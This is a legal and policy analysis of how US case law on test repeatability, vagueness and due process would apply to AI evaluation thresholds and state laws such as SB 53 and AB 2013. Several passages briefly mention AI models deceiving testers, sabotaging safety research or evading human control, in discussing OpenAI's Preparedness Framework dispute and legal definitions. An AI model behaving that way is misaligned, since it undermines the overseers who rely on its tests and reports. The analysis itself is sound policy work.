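A test can be well defined and still be hard to reproduce. NHTSA's Standard 121 required heavy trucks with air brakes to stop within a set distance, which the agency eventually relaxed to 293 feet from 60 miles per hour. In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the stopping distances from that speed. Its main reason was that the anti-lock devices trucks needed to meet the standard kept failing on the road. Spot checks by a freight company and General Motors had found between 48% and 65% of them not working.

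The court also examined the test. NHTSA described its test tracks by "skid number", a measure of grip, with 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one. A real surface's skid number changes over time and with use, so truck makers argued that the test was neither objective nor "practicable", another word in the same statute.

The judges agreed with half of this. They held that the test was objective under the *Chrysler* definition, because a truck would stop in the same distance on an exact duplicate of the surface. But they also held that it was not practicable, because a manufacturer could not be sure that its own track matched NHTSA's. To be safe, the manufacturer would have to test on a slicker surface than the rule required.

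NHTSA replied that it already allowed for this by running its own tests on a grippier surface, with a skid number of 85. The court held that manufacturers were entitled to criteria they could rely on, and that an informal assurance was not enough. When NHTSA gave a similar assurance about how smaller manufacturers could show due care, the judges pointed out that later officials might take a different view. The allowance might well have survived if NHTSA had written it into the rule.

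*Paccar* may be the closer precedent for AI evaluations. A tester can specify every setting of a software environment and still find six months later that its tools have changed or that the developer no longer offers the tested version of the model.

*Chrysler* and *Paccar* interpret the same statute, however, and don't set a rule for American agencies in general. The requirement still binds NHTSA, which now has to apply it to AI in cars. According to TTNews, the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles and write tests for them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA will have to describe a vehicle's behavior in traffic in objective terms, and that behavior is much harder to duplicate than a crash into a barrier.

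### Water fleas, wood stoves and tolerable error

Challengers do worse without an "objective terms" clause. American factories and sewage works need permits to discharge waste water, and some permits forbid discharges that are toxic overall, whatever they contain. Laboratories test for this by putting minnows, water fleas or algae in diluted waste water and recording how well they grow or reproduce. The results vary because living things vary. In *Edison Electric Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), industry groups and municipal dischargers challenged four of the EPA's test methods as too unreliable to use, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them.

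The two sides used essentially the same data but calculated different coefficients of variation. For one set of tests, the EPA's figure was about 0.43, while the challengers' method gave 1.47. Both calculations started from percentages that show how far a laboratory had to dilute each sample before it stopped causing harm. The challengers first converted these into "toxicity units" by dividing 100 by each percentage, which exaggerates the spread when a few samples look very toxic. For instance, readings of 100%, 100%, 100% and 10% have a coefficient of about 0.5, but converting them to toxicity units gives 1, 1, 1 and 10, which have a coefficient of 1.2.

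The court regarded the conversion as a clear mistake and accepted the EPA's figure, which was within the range for chemical tests already in use. The challengers may have deserved a little more sympathy, because a permit can state its limit in toxicity units, as in the court's example, which gives a discharger some reason to care how much results vary on that scale.

The dispute over false positives was similar. The EPA found a rate of 1.3% overall and no more than 5% for any single test, while the challengers put the rate at 12.5% to 56%. The EPA counted a false positive when a test found toxicity in a blank sample of clean water. The challengers counted every result above the median for that sample, and by that definition even an excellent test could have a rate near one half. The judges accepted that a discharger that was normally within its limit might occasionally fail a test, but they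 considered this ordinary imprecision, which affects every measurement and also lets some violators escape.

The court had several other reasons to trust the tests:

- More than 90% of the laboratories in the EPA's trial completed them correctly, working on samples whose contents they did not know.
- The EPA had withdrawn methods for which it could not find enough laboratories to run a trial.
- Each test compared exposed animals or plants with an unexposed group and counted only statistically significant differences.
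- The EPA had designed the tests to favour the discharger, allowing false positives of at most 5% but false negatives of up to 20%.
- Studies had linked the laboratory results to effects in real streams.

The challengers also complained that nobody had shown the tests to be accurate, meaning that their results matched a known true value. The court replied that this kind of toxicity has no true value apart from the test, because the test defines it. The same is true of AI benchmarks. A tester cannot build a model with exactly 40% hacking ability to check an evaluation, the way a chemist can mix a solution of known strength to check a measurement. An agency would have to defend a benchmark as the EPA defended its tests, by showing that it is precise and that its results relate to real-world outcomes.

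*Edison Electric* concerned only the methods, and dischargers could still argue that a particular result was wrong. The EPA had warned against seeking a civil penalty based on a single test. The judges might have been stricter if one bad result could have closed a plant.

The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in a case about wood heaters. Since 1988 the EPA had certified heater models by laboratory test, and it could later order a retest. At first only the original laboratory could do the retest, because the EPA did not yet know how much results varied between laboratories. A 2015 rule let any approved laboratory do it. The trade association objected, citing a study in which a second laboratory's result could differ by 4.9 to 9.8 grams of smoke particles per hour. The original emission limits had been only 4.1 and 7.5 grams per hour, so variation that large would have made the retests nearly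 meaningless.

The EPA answered that the study had serious flaws and that other data showed less of a problem. It also allowed only better-controlled test methods, added a margin to the emission limit, and let manufacturers submit evidence before it revoked a certificate. The D.C. Circuit upheld the retests in *Hearth, Patio & Barbecue Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021) because it found that the EPA had explained its change of position and had substantial evidence for it.

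A coefficient of 0.43 is more than four times the level at which NHTSA calls a crash dummy unacceptable, yet the water tests survived judicial review. American law requires near-perfect repeatability only where a statute does. Otherwise, an agency must measure the test's error, compare it with a sensible benchmark, and justify relying on the test despite that error. An agency that had never measured the error would struggle to defend the test even under ordinary arbitrariness review.

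### How often would an AI model cross the line by luck?

Suppose a law imposes security duties on any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. One model has a true pass rate of 45%, meaning that it would solve 45% of an unlimited supply of similar tasks. It should escape the duties, but the regulator sees only its score on a limited number. If the tasks are independent of each other, the standard deviation of the score is

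$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks this comes to about 5 percentage points, so the threshold is only one standard deviation away and the model has about an 18% chance of reaching it. With 1,000 tasks the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points and the chance drops below 0.1%. Errors happen in the other direction too. A model with a true pass rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50 on the 100-task test.

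Those figures depend heavily on the tasks being independent. If the 1,000 tasks came in groups of ten so similar that a model solved either all ten or none, they would provide no more information than 100 independent tasks, and the risk would return to 18%. The same arithmetic applies to measured rates of AI misconduct, which may come from a few dozen runs.

More tasks also do nothing about variation in the set-up. One laboratory may write clearer instructions than another, supply better tools, or let the model think for longer before it answers. Each choice moves the true pass rate itself, for every task at once. If s is the standard deviation of those shifts from one laboratory to the next, the formula becomes

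$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + s^2}$$

and only the first term shrinks as n grows. If s were 5 percentage points, the model with an average pass rate of 45% would face these chances of reaching the threshold:

| | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same set-up every time | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| Set-up varies between laboratories | 26% | 17% |

Even with a million tasks, the risk in the second row would stay at about 16%. Estimating s would require a trial in which several laboratories tested the same models, like the EPA's study of its water tests.

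The regulator could instead fix the instructions, tools and effort settings in the rule, as NHTSA fixed the design of its crash-test dummies. That would bring s close to zero, but the fixed set-up might understate what the model could do with more skilled users. A repeatable test can still be a bad one, as Dyson established in the European Union by challenging vacuum-cleaner tests that used an empty dust container.

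A tolerance band deals with the remaining error. The law could keep its threshold at 50% but impose the duties only when a score is high enough that it is unlikely to be due to bad luck. On 100 tasks with a fixed set-up, a model whose true rate was exactly 50% would have less than a 5% chance of scoring 59 or more, so the regulator could act at 59. The 45% model would then be caught by chance only about 0.3% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 55% would be missed roughly three times out of four. On 1,000 tasks the regulator could act at 52.7%, and the 55% model would be missed only about 7% of the time. A regulator that uses a tolerance band therefore needs a large test to avoid missing too many models that are over the threshold.

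A repeat-test rule would impose the duties only if the model crossed the threshold twice. With 100 fresh tasks each time, the 45% model's chance of incurring the duties falls from 18% to about 3%, while the 55% model's chance of escaping them rises from 13% to 25%. Rerunning the old tasks would help much less, because any that happened to suit the model the first time would suit it again. Having a second laboratory run the repeat test would also catch some of the variation in set-up.

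The rule would have to limit the number of attempts. If one score below 50 were enough to escape, the developer of the 55% model would have about an even chance of getting one within five tries, each on a fresh set of 100 tasks. After *Paccar*, the agency would be wise to put the band or the retest procedure in the text of the rule, so that a later official could not quietly drop it.

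## When is a duty tied to AI risk too vague to enforce?

American courts rarely strike down a business regulation as vague just because it uses a word like "unreasonable". They are more likely to do so if the word applies to an imagined situation rather than actual events. A duty to keep a model's "risk" low is therefore easier to attack than a duty that depends on what the model did in a specified test, though even the "risk" duty would often survive. Developers can bring a vagueness challenge, but not an arbitrariness challenge, against the state statutes that impose most American AI duties.

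### Fair notice and limits on officials

Under the vagueness doctrine, which rests on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law must give notice to the people it governs and limit the officials who enforce it. If a statute banned "dangerous models" without further detail, developers could not tell which models to withhold, and an attorney general could use the ban against any company they disliked.

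In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained why businesses get less protection from vague laws. A village near Chicago required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories, complained that it could not tell which goods needed one. All eight participating justices upheld the ordinance. They read "designed" to mean the features a manufacturer gives an item, and "marketed" to mean how a shop displays it. Flipside kept its pipes close to books with titles like *Marijuana Grower's Guide*.

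The justices reasoned that companies have to plan, so a court can expect them to read the law before they act, and they can often ask officials what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness where the penalties are civil or where the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing, but less where the law threatens free speech. Large AI developers have lawyers and regular contact with government, so courts would have little sympathy for them as businesses. A free-speech argument could help them more, because many AI statutes require companies to publish information.

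Justice Gorsuch does not accept the gentler vagueness test for civil laws. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), a deportation case, he wrote separately that civil penalties are now often harsher than criminal ones. No other justice joined that part of his argument, but a developer facing a very large fine would quote it.

A vagueness challenge can succeed without invalidating the rule, as in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). In 2001 the Federal Communications Commission had told broadcasters that it would judge indecency partly by whether a programme dwelt on sexual material or repeated it at length. In 2004 it announced that a single expletive could be enough. It then applied the new policy to swearing at two earlier awards shows on Fox and fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million for roughly seven seconds of nudity in a 2003 police drama. The Supreme Court unanimously set these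 decisions aside because the broadcasters had no fair notice when the programmes aired. It did not decide whether the policy was too vague.

The Commission had not fined Fox, and it promised not to hold the broadcasts against the network later. The justices gave that promise no weight, much as the judges in *Chrysler* and *Paccar* had dismissed NHTSA's assurances about its tests. If an AI regulator decided in June that a certain test result counted as a "serious risk", it would have trouble punishing a company for a release in May.

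### When a valid rule cannot support a penalty

Federal agencies face a related limit when they punish someone for breaking a technical rule. General Electric used to clean out old electrical transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. EPA rules required companies to flush the transformers with solvent and then burn the dirty solvent. At a plant in Georgia, the company distilled the solvent first, burned the separated PCBs, and reused the recovered solvent. The EPA treated the distillation as a violation and fined the company $25,000.

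In *General Electric Company v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of its rules but threw out the fine. The judges asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's other public statements. General Electric could not have, because the rules did not clearly address distillation, different parts of the EPA disagreed about them, and the agency's explanation shifted during the case.

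An AI agency could meet this standard fairly easily. It could publish its interpretation, or warn a developer in writing before the release, since the D.C. Circuit noted that advance warning will often be enough notice. If the agency's staff disagree about whether a test result crosses the line, it should settle the disagreement before fining anyone. The *General Electric* rule concerns penalties, so it is less helpful to a company that only wants permission, like the vaping firms whose applications the FDA refused. It also binds federal agencies, not state attorneys general, who must satisfy the due process clause more generally.

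### Real conduct and imagined cases

The most useful vagueness case for AI law is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Federal law set a maximum of ten years in prison for a felon who possessed a gun, but a minimum of fifteen if the person had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. The definition of "violent felony" included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any other crime whose conduct presents a "serious potential risk" of physical injury. The length of Samuel Johnson's sentence depended on whether that last clause covered an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

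Earlier rulings required judges applying the clause to assess the crime in general, not what Johnson had actually done. Judges had to imagine the crime's "ordinary case", estimate how likely that case was to injure someone, and decide whether the likelihood was high enough. For attempted burglary, one judge might picture a homeowner who confronts the burglar and another might picture someone shouting from a window while the burglar runs off, and the statute gave no way to choose between them.

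Justice Scalia, writing for six justices, found that two uncertainties together made the clause void. Judges did not know how to estimate the risk of an imaginary crime or how much risk was enough. The crimes named in the clause were little help with the amount because their dangers differ so much. The Supreme Court had tried to explain the clause in four cases between 2007 and 2011 without finding a test that lower courts could apply consistently.

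The government warned that the ruling would endanger dozens of laws that use phrases like "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk". The majority replied that almost all of those laws apply the phrase to what a particular defendant did on a particular occasion, and it did not doubt that such laws are generally constitutional. Justice Alito, the only justice who would have ruled against Johnson, wanted to uphold the clause by reading it the same way. The majority and Alito therefore mostly agreed that a loose risk standard is acceptable when judges apply it to real facts.

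Governments used to defend laws against vagueness challenges by citing *Hoffman Estates* for the idea that a law survives unless it is vague in every application. The *Johnson* majority also rejected this idea, so a state could not save a vague AI statute merely by describing one model that the statute obviously covers.

The problem with imagined facts also arose in a much older case about prices. Kentucky allowed companies to combine, but not to raise the price of goods above their "real value", which its courts defined as the price in a fair market under normal conditions. In *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), Justice Holmes objected that a maker of farm machinery had to guess what buyers would have paid if conditions had been different. Yet a year earlier he had held that the federal antitrust law was clear enough to support criminal charges, even though guilt depended on whether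 someone had restrained trade "unduly". He thought the law often punished people for misjudging a matter of degree.

### A model's risk and a model's test result

A statute that forbade the release of any model posing a "serious risk" of catastrophe would have some of the faults of the clause in *Johnson*. To estimate the risk, a judge would have to imagine who will use the model, what they will try, how often the safeguards will stop them and how well their victims will defend themselves. Small differences in these guesses compound. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a major cyberattack. If the safeguards stop 99% of them and 1% of the rest succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year. If the safeguards stop 90% and 10% of the rest succeed, it is 10 a year. Two sensible experts could easily differ that much, and even if they agreed, the statute would still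 need to define how large a risk counts as serious.

The law in *Johnson* required courts to judge the risk of a crime in general, such as attempted burglary, whereas an AI model is a particular product with its own test record. Courts often decide whether a particular product was unreasonably dangerous. *Johnson* also involved years in prison, while AI statutes mostly impose civil penalties on companies. A challenge to the whole statute would therefore probably fail. A developer would have a better chance arguing that the statute gave no warning about its own model, especially if the model had done well in tests and officials relied on a scenario that nobody had written down beforehand.

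The wording of the duty determines how much a judge has to imagine:

| Duty | What the judge must decide | Likely strength of a vagueness challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Secure any model that solves 40% of a published set of tasks | What the model scored | Very weak |
| Take reasonable care to prevent a defined catastrophe | What the developer knew and did | Weak |
| Do not release a model if your tests show that it poses a serious risk | What the tests found and how much risk is serious | Moderate |
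| Do not release a model that poses a serious risk | How strangers will use the model, and how much risk is serious | Strongest, though still uncertain |

Judging a model's disposition can require similar imagination. If a law prohibited models that "tend to deceive", a judge would need to know in which situations, and might end up imagining the ordinary conversation as judges once imagined the ordinary burglary. But a rule that specified 500 situations, a definition of deception and a maximum failure rate would be about as clear as one based on hacking tasks. Vagueness therefore depends more on whether the law specifies the test than on whether the test measures a capability or a disposition.

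### "Unreasonable risk" in the California and New York bills

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban for large developers. Both bills defined the harm in some detail. New York's definition required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, but neither bill specified how probable the harm had to be before the risk became unreasonable.

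That omission alone would probably not have made the bans void. The *Johnson* majority said its ruling did not endanger the phrase "unreasonable risk," among others, and the Consumer Product Safety Act already requires sellers to report products that create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. In *United States v. Mirama Enterprises* (2004), the Ninth Circuit upheld a $300,000 penalty against a company that had been slow to report exploding juicers. But that company already had complaints from injured customers, while a frontier developer would have to judge the risk of a catastrophe that had never occurred.

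SB 1047 partly solved this problem. Its final text required courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar companies. These are facts about conduct, and under *Johnson* a standard applied to such facts is less likely to be vague. New York's original ban was more open to a vagueness challenge because it depended on whether deployment "would create" an unreasonable risk and gave courts no comparable guidance.

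Lawmakers have tended to supplement or replace vague terms with numbers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, including evading human control by deception. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes that definition as dependent on subjective evaluations. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, companies only had to check their models against a placeholder threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The drafters of SB 1047 likewise dropped their clause about benchmark performance and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

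New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to replace the definition of a frontier model with California's simpler one, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Maldonado also argues that the 10²⁶ threshold has no strong technical basis and cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. If that projection is right, the threshold will cover far more models than legislators had in mind. Neither problem makes it vague, because every developer will still know whether their models exceed it.

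### When the developer writes the standard

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly does not specify how much risk is too much. According to Fortune (2026), companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Each developer chooses the capability thresholds in its framework, describes what it will do when a model reaches them, and must then follow the framework. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

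This arrangement answers much of the notice objection, since a company can hardly complain that it did not know what its own document required. It also limits the enforcer, who must apply the published text rather than a private view of safety. But the dispute then shifts to what the developer promised.

This question arose in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released it without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026)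 reports the allegation and the company's reply.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not shown such autonomy. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

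Courts often read an unclear contract term against whoever drafted it, but in penalty cases they tend to give the benefit of the doubt to whoever faces the penalty. These principles conflict under SB 53 because OpenAI both wrote the framework and faces the penalty. *General Electric* helps OpenAI only a little, because the unclear text in that case was the government's and General Electric could not have rewritten it. A developer can revise its own framework if it publishes any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A court might therefore have to decide whether OpenAI's safety report explained the old promise or made a new one.

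Better drafting would not have ended the argument, because even on OpenAI's reading, the duty depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company said it had no definitive way to measure that. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even a duty based on a capability, such as long-range autonomy, can be hard to apply when nobody has agreed on how to test for it.

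As far as Nolan reports, California's Attorney General has not publicly taken a side in this dispute. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The allegation therefore remains unproven, and it does not establish how a court would read a framework under SB 53.

The dispute shows that developers have an incentive to write vague commitments. A promise to take "appropriate measures" at "elevated risk" is much harder for the state to enforce than one that names a test, a score and a safeguard. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance, but that helps little when the original promise committed the developer to almost nothing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law as setting a very low floor, since companies may adopt whatever plan they like. A legislature could raise that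 floor by requiring the framework to identify the evaluation, the result that triggers action and the action. Federal drafters face a similar choice with phrases such as the FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels" of risk.

### xAI's vagueness claims

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged two state AI laws as vague. Neither law makes a duty depend on a model's evaluation score, but the suits give an early indication of how developers will use the doctrine.

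Colorado's 2024 law aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems. In April 2026 xAI told a federal court in Denver that the law left key terms undefined and "invites arbitrary enforcement" (The Colorado Sun, 2026). One disputed term was "historical discrimination" (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, 2026). Later that month a magistrate judge granted a joint request to suspend enforcement. xAI would have 28 days to renew its challenge after the state adopted implementing rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026).

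Colorado repealed its AI Act on 14 May and replaced it with a law that requires compliance from January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). No court therefore ruled on whether the original wording was too vague. In October, Mills reported that the litigation was continuing and enforcement was still suspended while the Attorney General prepared a hearing on rules for the new law (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

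The California suit has gone further. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company made four main complaints about the wording:

- the statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", so a developer cannot tell whether to list each source or only broad categories;
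- nothing indicates whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages;
- the list of topics is open-ended, because the summary must include them but is "not limited to" them;
- one passage refers to data used to train a model and another to data used in its development, which could be a much larger collection.

The complaint about length has some merit. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that the statute does not specify how detailed the summary must be. xAI had a practical reason to worry because it had published a short disclosure in December 2025 and California would not rule out enforcement against it.

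Judge Jesus Bernal nevertheless refused to block the law in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that he found the record too undeveloped to support the vagueness claim. He observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He also relied on Ninth Circuit precedent that a list of criteria can give fair warning without being exhaustive. A court might one day need to decide whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, but xAI had not alleged that it operated any.

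AI companies should expect the point about "dataset" to come up again. A developer that uses "catastrophic risk" or "high capability" in its own framework, and trains staff to apply the term, will find it harder to tell a judge that nobody knows what the term means. But a company may use a word confidently internally and still not know how the state will interpret it.

The ruling was only about temporary relief, so it did not settle whether AB 2013 is too vague. xAI appealed and repeated the vagueness claim. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later. The district court has paused its proceedings during the appeal, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

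## What must a developer be shown, and allowed to contest, before a test result binds it?

A developer can know exactly which score triggers a legal duty and still be unable to check that its model received that score. The vagueness doctrine doesn't address this problem, but procedural due process, which the Fifth Amendment requires of the federal government and the Fourteenth of the states, can. Before acting against a particular company, officials normally have to tell it what they plan to do, show it their unclassified evidence and let it reply. They seldom have to hold a hearing that resembles a trial, and in an emergency they can act before hearing the company's reply.

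### How much procedure is enough?

George Eldridge had received federal disability payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. It wrote to him with its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge answered that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, but the agency made its conclusion final and the payments stopped. He sued, arguing that the government owed him a hearing before it cut him off, as it did for people on welfare.

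Justice Powell, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), set out what a court should weigh in such a case:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra safeguard.

Eldridge lost. Disability payments, unlike welfare, did not depend on being poor, and anyone who won an appeal would get back pay, although the appeal could take more than a year. Decisions about disability also relied mostly on doctors' reports. Powell thought these were easier to document than the facts in a welfare case, where officials often have to judge whether someone is telling the truth.

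The agency's extensive disclosure also mattered to the US Supreme Court, which noted that a recipient's representative could read everything the agency relied on, and that the recipient got a summary of the evidence and a chance to answer it before the payments stopped. Opponents of the system pointed out that 58.6% of one group of appeals succeeded, but the justices gave this little weight, partly because recipients could submit new evidence on appeal.

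*Mathews* gives some support to the idea that capability findings are easier to defend. A log of a model breaking into a practice network is somewhat like an X-ray. A finding that the model was trying to mislead its testers is closer to a judgment about a witness's honesty, so a court would probably want the developer to have more opportunity to contest it. This support is limited because the medical reports in *Mathews* were routine, and few AI evaluations are.

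### An order to delay a release

If a federal agency found that a model crossed a hacking threshold and ordered the developer to withhold it for 60 days, a court would first ask whether the developer had any liberty or property at stake. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor on a one-year contract had only a hope of being rehired, so the university didn't owe him a hearing or reasons.

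Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet, though a developer could point to the money it has already spent. A developer whose model is on sale has a much better claim, because it has contracts with customers and courts treat valid contracts as property. Whether a developer has a protected interest in a finished model awaiting a licence would depend on the statute. It has one if the agency must approve every model that scores below the threshold, but may not if approval is entirely at the agency's discretion.

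Assume the developer gets past that step. It is far less vulnerable than someone on welfare, since it probably has other models to sell. But the government would rarely have to compensate it for lost sales, and a competitor might release something better during the 60 days.

The risk of error depends on how close the score was to the threshold. If it was just over, a repeat test on fresh tasks would make a chance error much less likely, which is the kind of benefit courts consider under *Mathews*. The repeat test would also clear more models that really are over the threshold, which counts on the government's side. Letting the developer read the logs would catch other mistakes, such as a faulty grading script or the wrong version of the model. Neither safeguard would matter much for a model that scored far above the threshold.

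The government's interest is strongest before release, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. But reading the logs of the model's own runs takes only days, so a court would probably expect the developer to receive those logs, written notice of the score and the reasons, and a short period to reply in writing before the order takes effect. It probably would not require a hearing with cross-examination.

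In an emergency, officials may act before hearing from the affected party. The Supreme Court has allowed this when officials seized diseased food and when they suspended the licence of a driver who refused a breath test. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an imminently dangerous model the same way.

Mark and Scher go further in their executive summary, calling due-process concerns about model approval "negligible", but they are more cautious in the body of the paper. They discuss *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver was likely to be at fault. They accept that an AI company might likewise be entitled to a hearing before it loses a licence.

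Calling the due process risk "negligible" is about right if the question is whether Congress can require approval at all, because procedural due process governs how officials decide, not which powers they have. But it is too optimistic about individual decisions. Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt AI approval rules from public comment. A developer that could not dispute the threshold when the agency wrote it would fight harder when the agency applied it, and might have little except the Constitution to rely on.

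### Scores that teachers could not check

The closest American case about a secret test concerns Houston schoolteachers. From 2011 the school district rated many of them with software from a private company, SAS. The software compared their students' progress on standardised tests with the statewide average. SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a contract. It aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

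SAS would not show its code to the teachers or the district, and the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might alter everyone else's results.

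In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss a procedural due process claim brought by nine teachers and their union. He relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), a Fifth Circuit case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but the Fifth Circuit held that this was not enough.

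Smith thought the teachers had an even better argument in one respect, because a drug test detects a physical substance by a widely accepted method, whereas the SAS score was supposed to measure an intangible trait by a new method that academics still disputed. He did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. If the scores had to stay secret, the remedy was for the district to stop using them for decisions of this kind.

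The teachers' other claims failed. They argued that using the scores was irrational because the scores were biased and volatile and often disagreed with other measures of teaching. Smith answered that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He cited, among other cases, a Tennessee ruling that a 68% confidence level must be rational because a civil trial requires only 51%. That comparison is statistically poor, because at a 68% level about a third of teachers whose true effect was exactly average would be rated above or below average by chance. But a policy based on poor statistics can still pass the rationality test.

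The vagueness claim failed because the teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. Smith wrote that a clear rule can still be unfair or prone to error. He also rejected an equal-protection claim, which alleged that the district had pressed supervisors to match their classroom ratings to the scores.

The teachers could therefore challenge whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, but not whether the scores measured good teaching. An AI developer should expect the same limit. Due process can help it reproduce a test result, but an objection to the test's validity belongs under arbitrary-and-capricious review, if that is available.

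Smith's opinion is a pretrial ruling by one magistrate judge and does not bind other courts. Education Week (2017) reported that the case settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standard Smith described.

An AI developer starts from a better position than the Houston teachers because it has the model, the equivalent of the urine sample in *Banks*, and can test it as often as it likes. But it may lack the tasks, the set-up and the scoring rules. If another language model graded the answers, the developer would also need to know which model it was and what instructions it had. An agency that bought scores from an outside evaluator, never audited them and withheld the logs would be in much the same position as the Houston district.

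### What the government can withhold for security reasons

The D.C. Circuit considered the secrecy of national security evidence in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four firms that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials chaired by the Treasury Secretary, concluded that the purchase threatened national security and stopped construction. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had filed papers, answered questions and given officials a presentation, but nobody had shown it the evidence against it.

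The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to notice, to the unclassified evidence and to a chance to rebut it before the president acted. Meeting officials was not enough, because the company could not address concerns it had not been told about. The court held that national security justified withholding only the classified evidence, rejecting the government's argument that security outweighed any further procedure. It ruled for Ralls without knowing whether disclosure would have changed the president's decision.

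A statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges allowed a constitutional complaint about the procedure because they found no clear sign that Congress had meant to exclude one. They also held that Ralls had not given up its rights by buying the firms without first asking for approval, since asking was voluntary. They agreed to consider the committee's order, though it was in force for only 57 days, because orders that short end before a court can reach a final judgment and Ralls could reasonably expect to face another.

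A developer could use all of these points against a brief, security-based order about an AI model. But Ralls won only the right to see documents and reply to them. The judges left it to the president to decide whether the purchase threatened security, so the ruling didn't entitle Ralls to keep its wind farms. *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* records that the government later handed over the documents. In an AI case, the government could withhold the most important evidence by classifying the test.

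### A classified benchmark and a voluntary review

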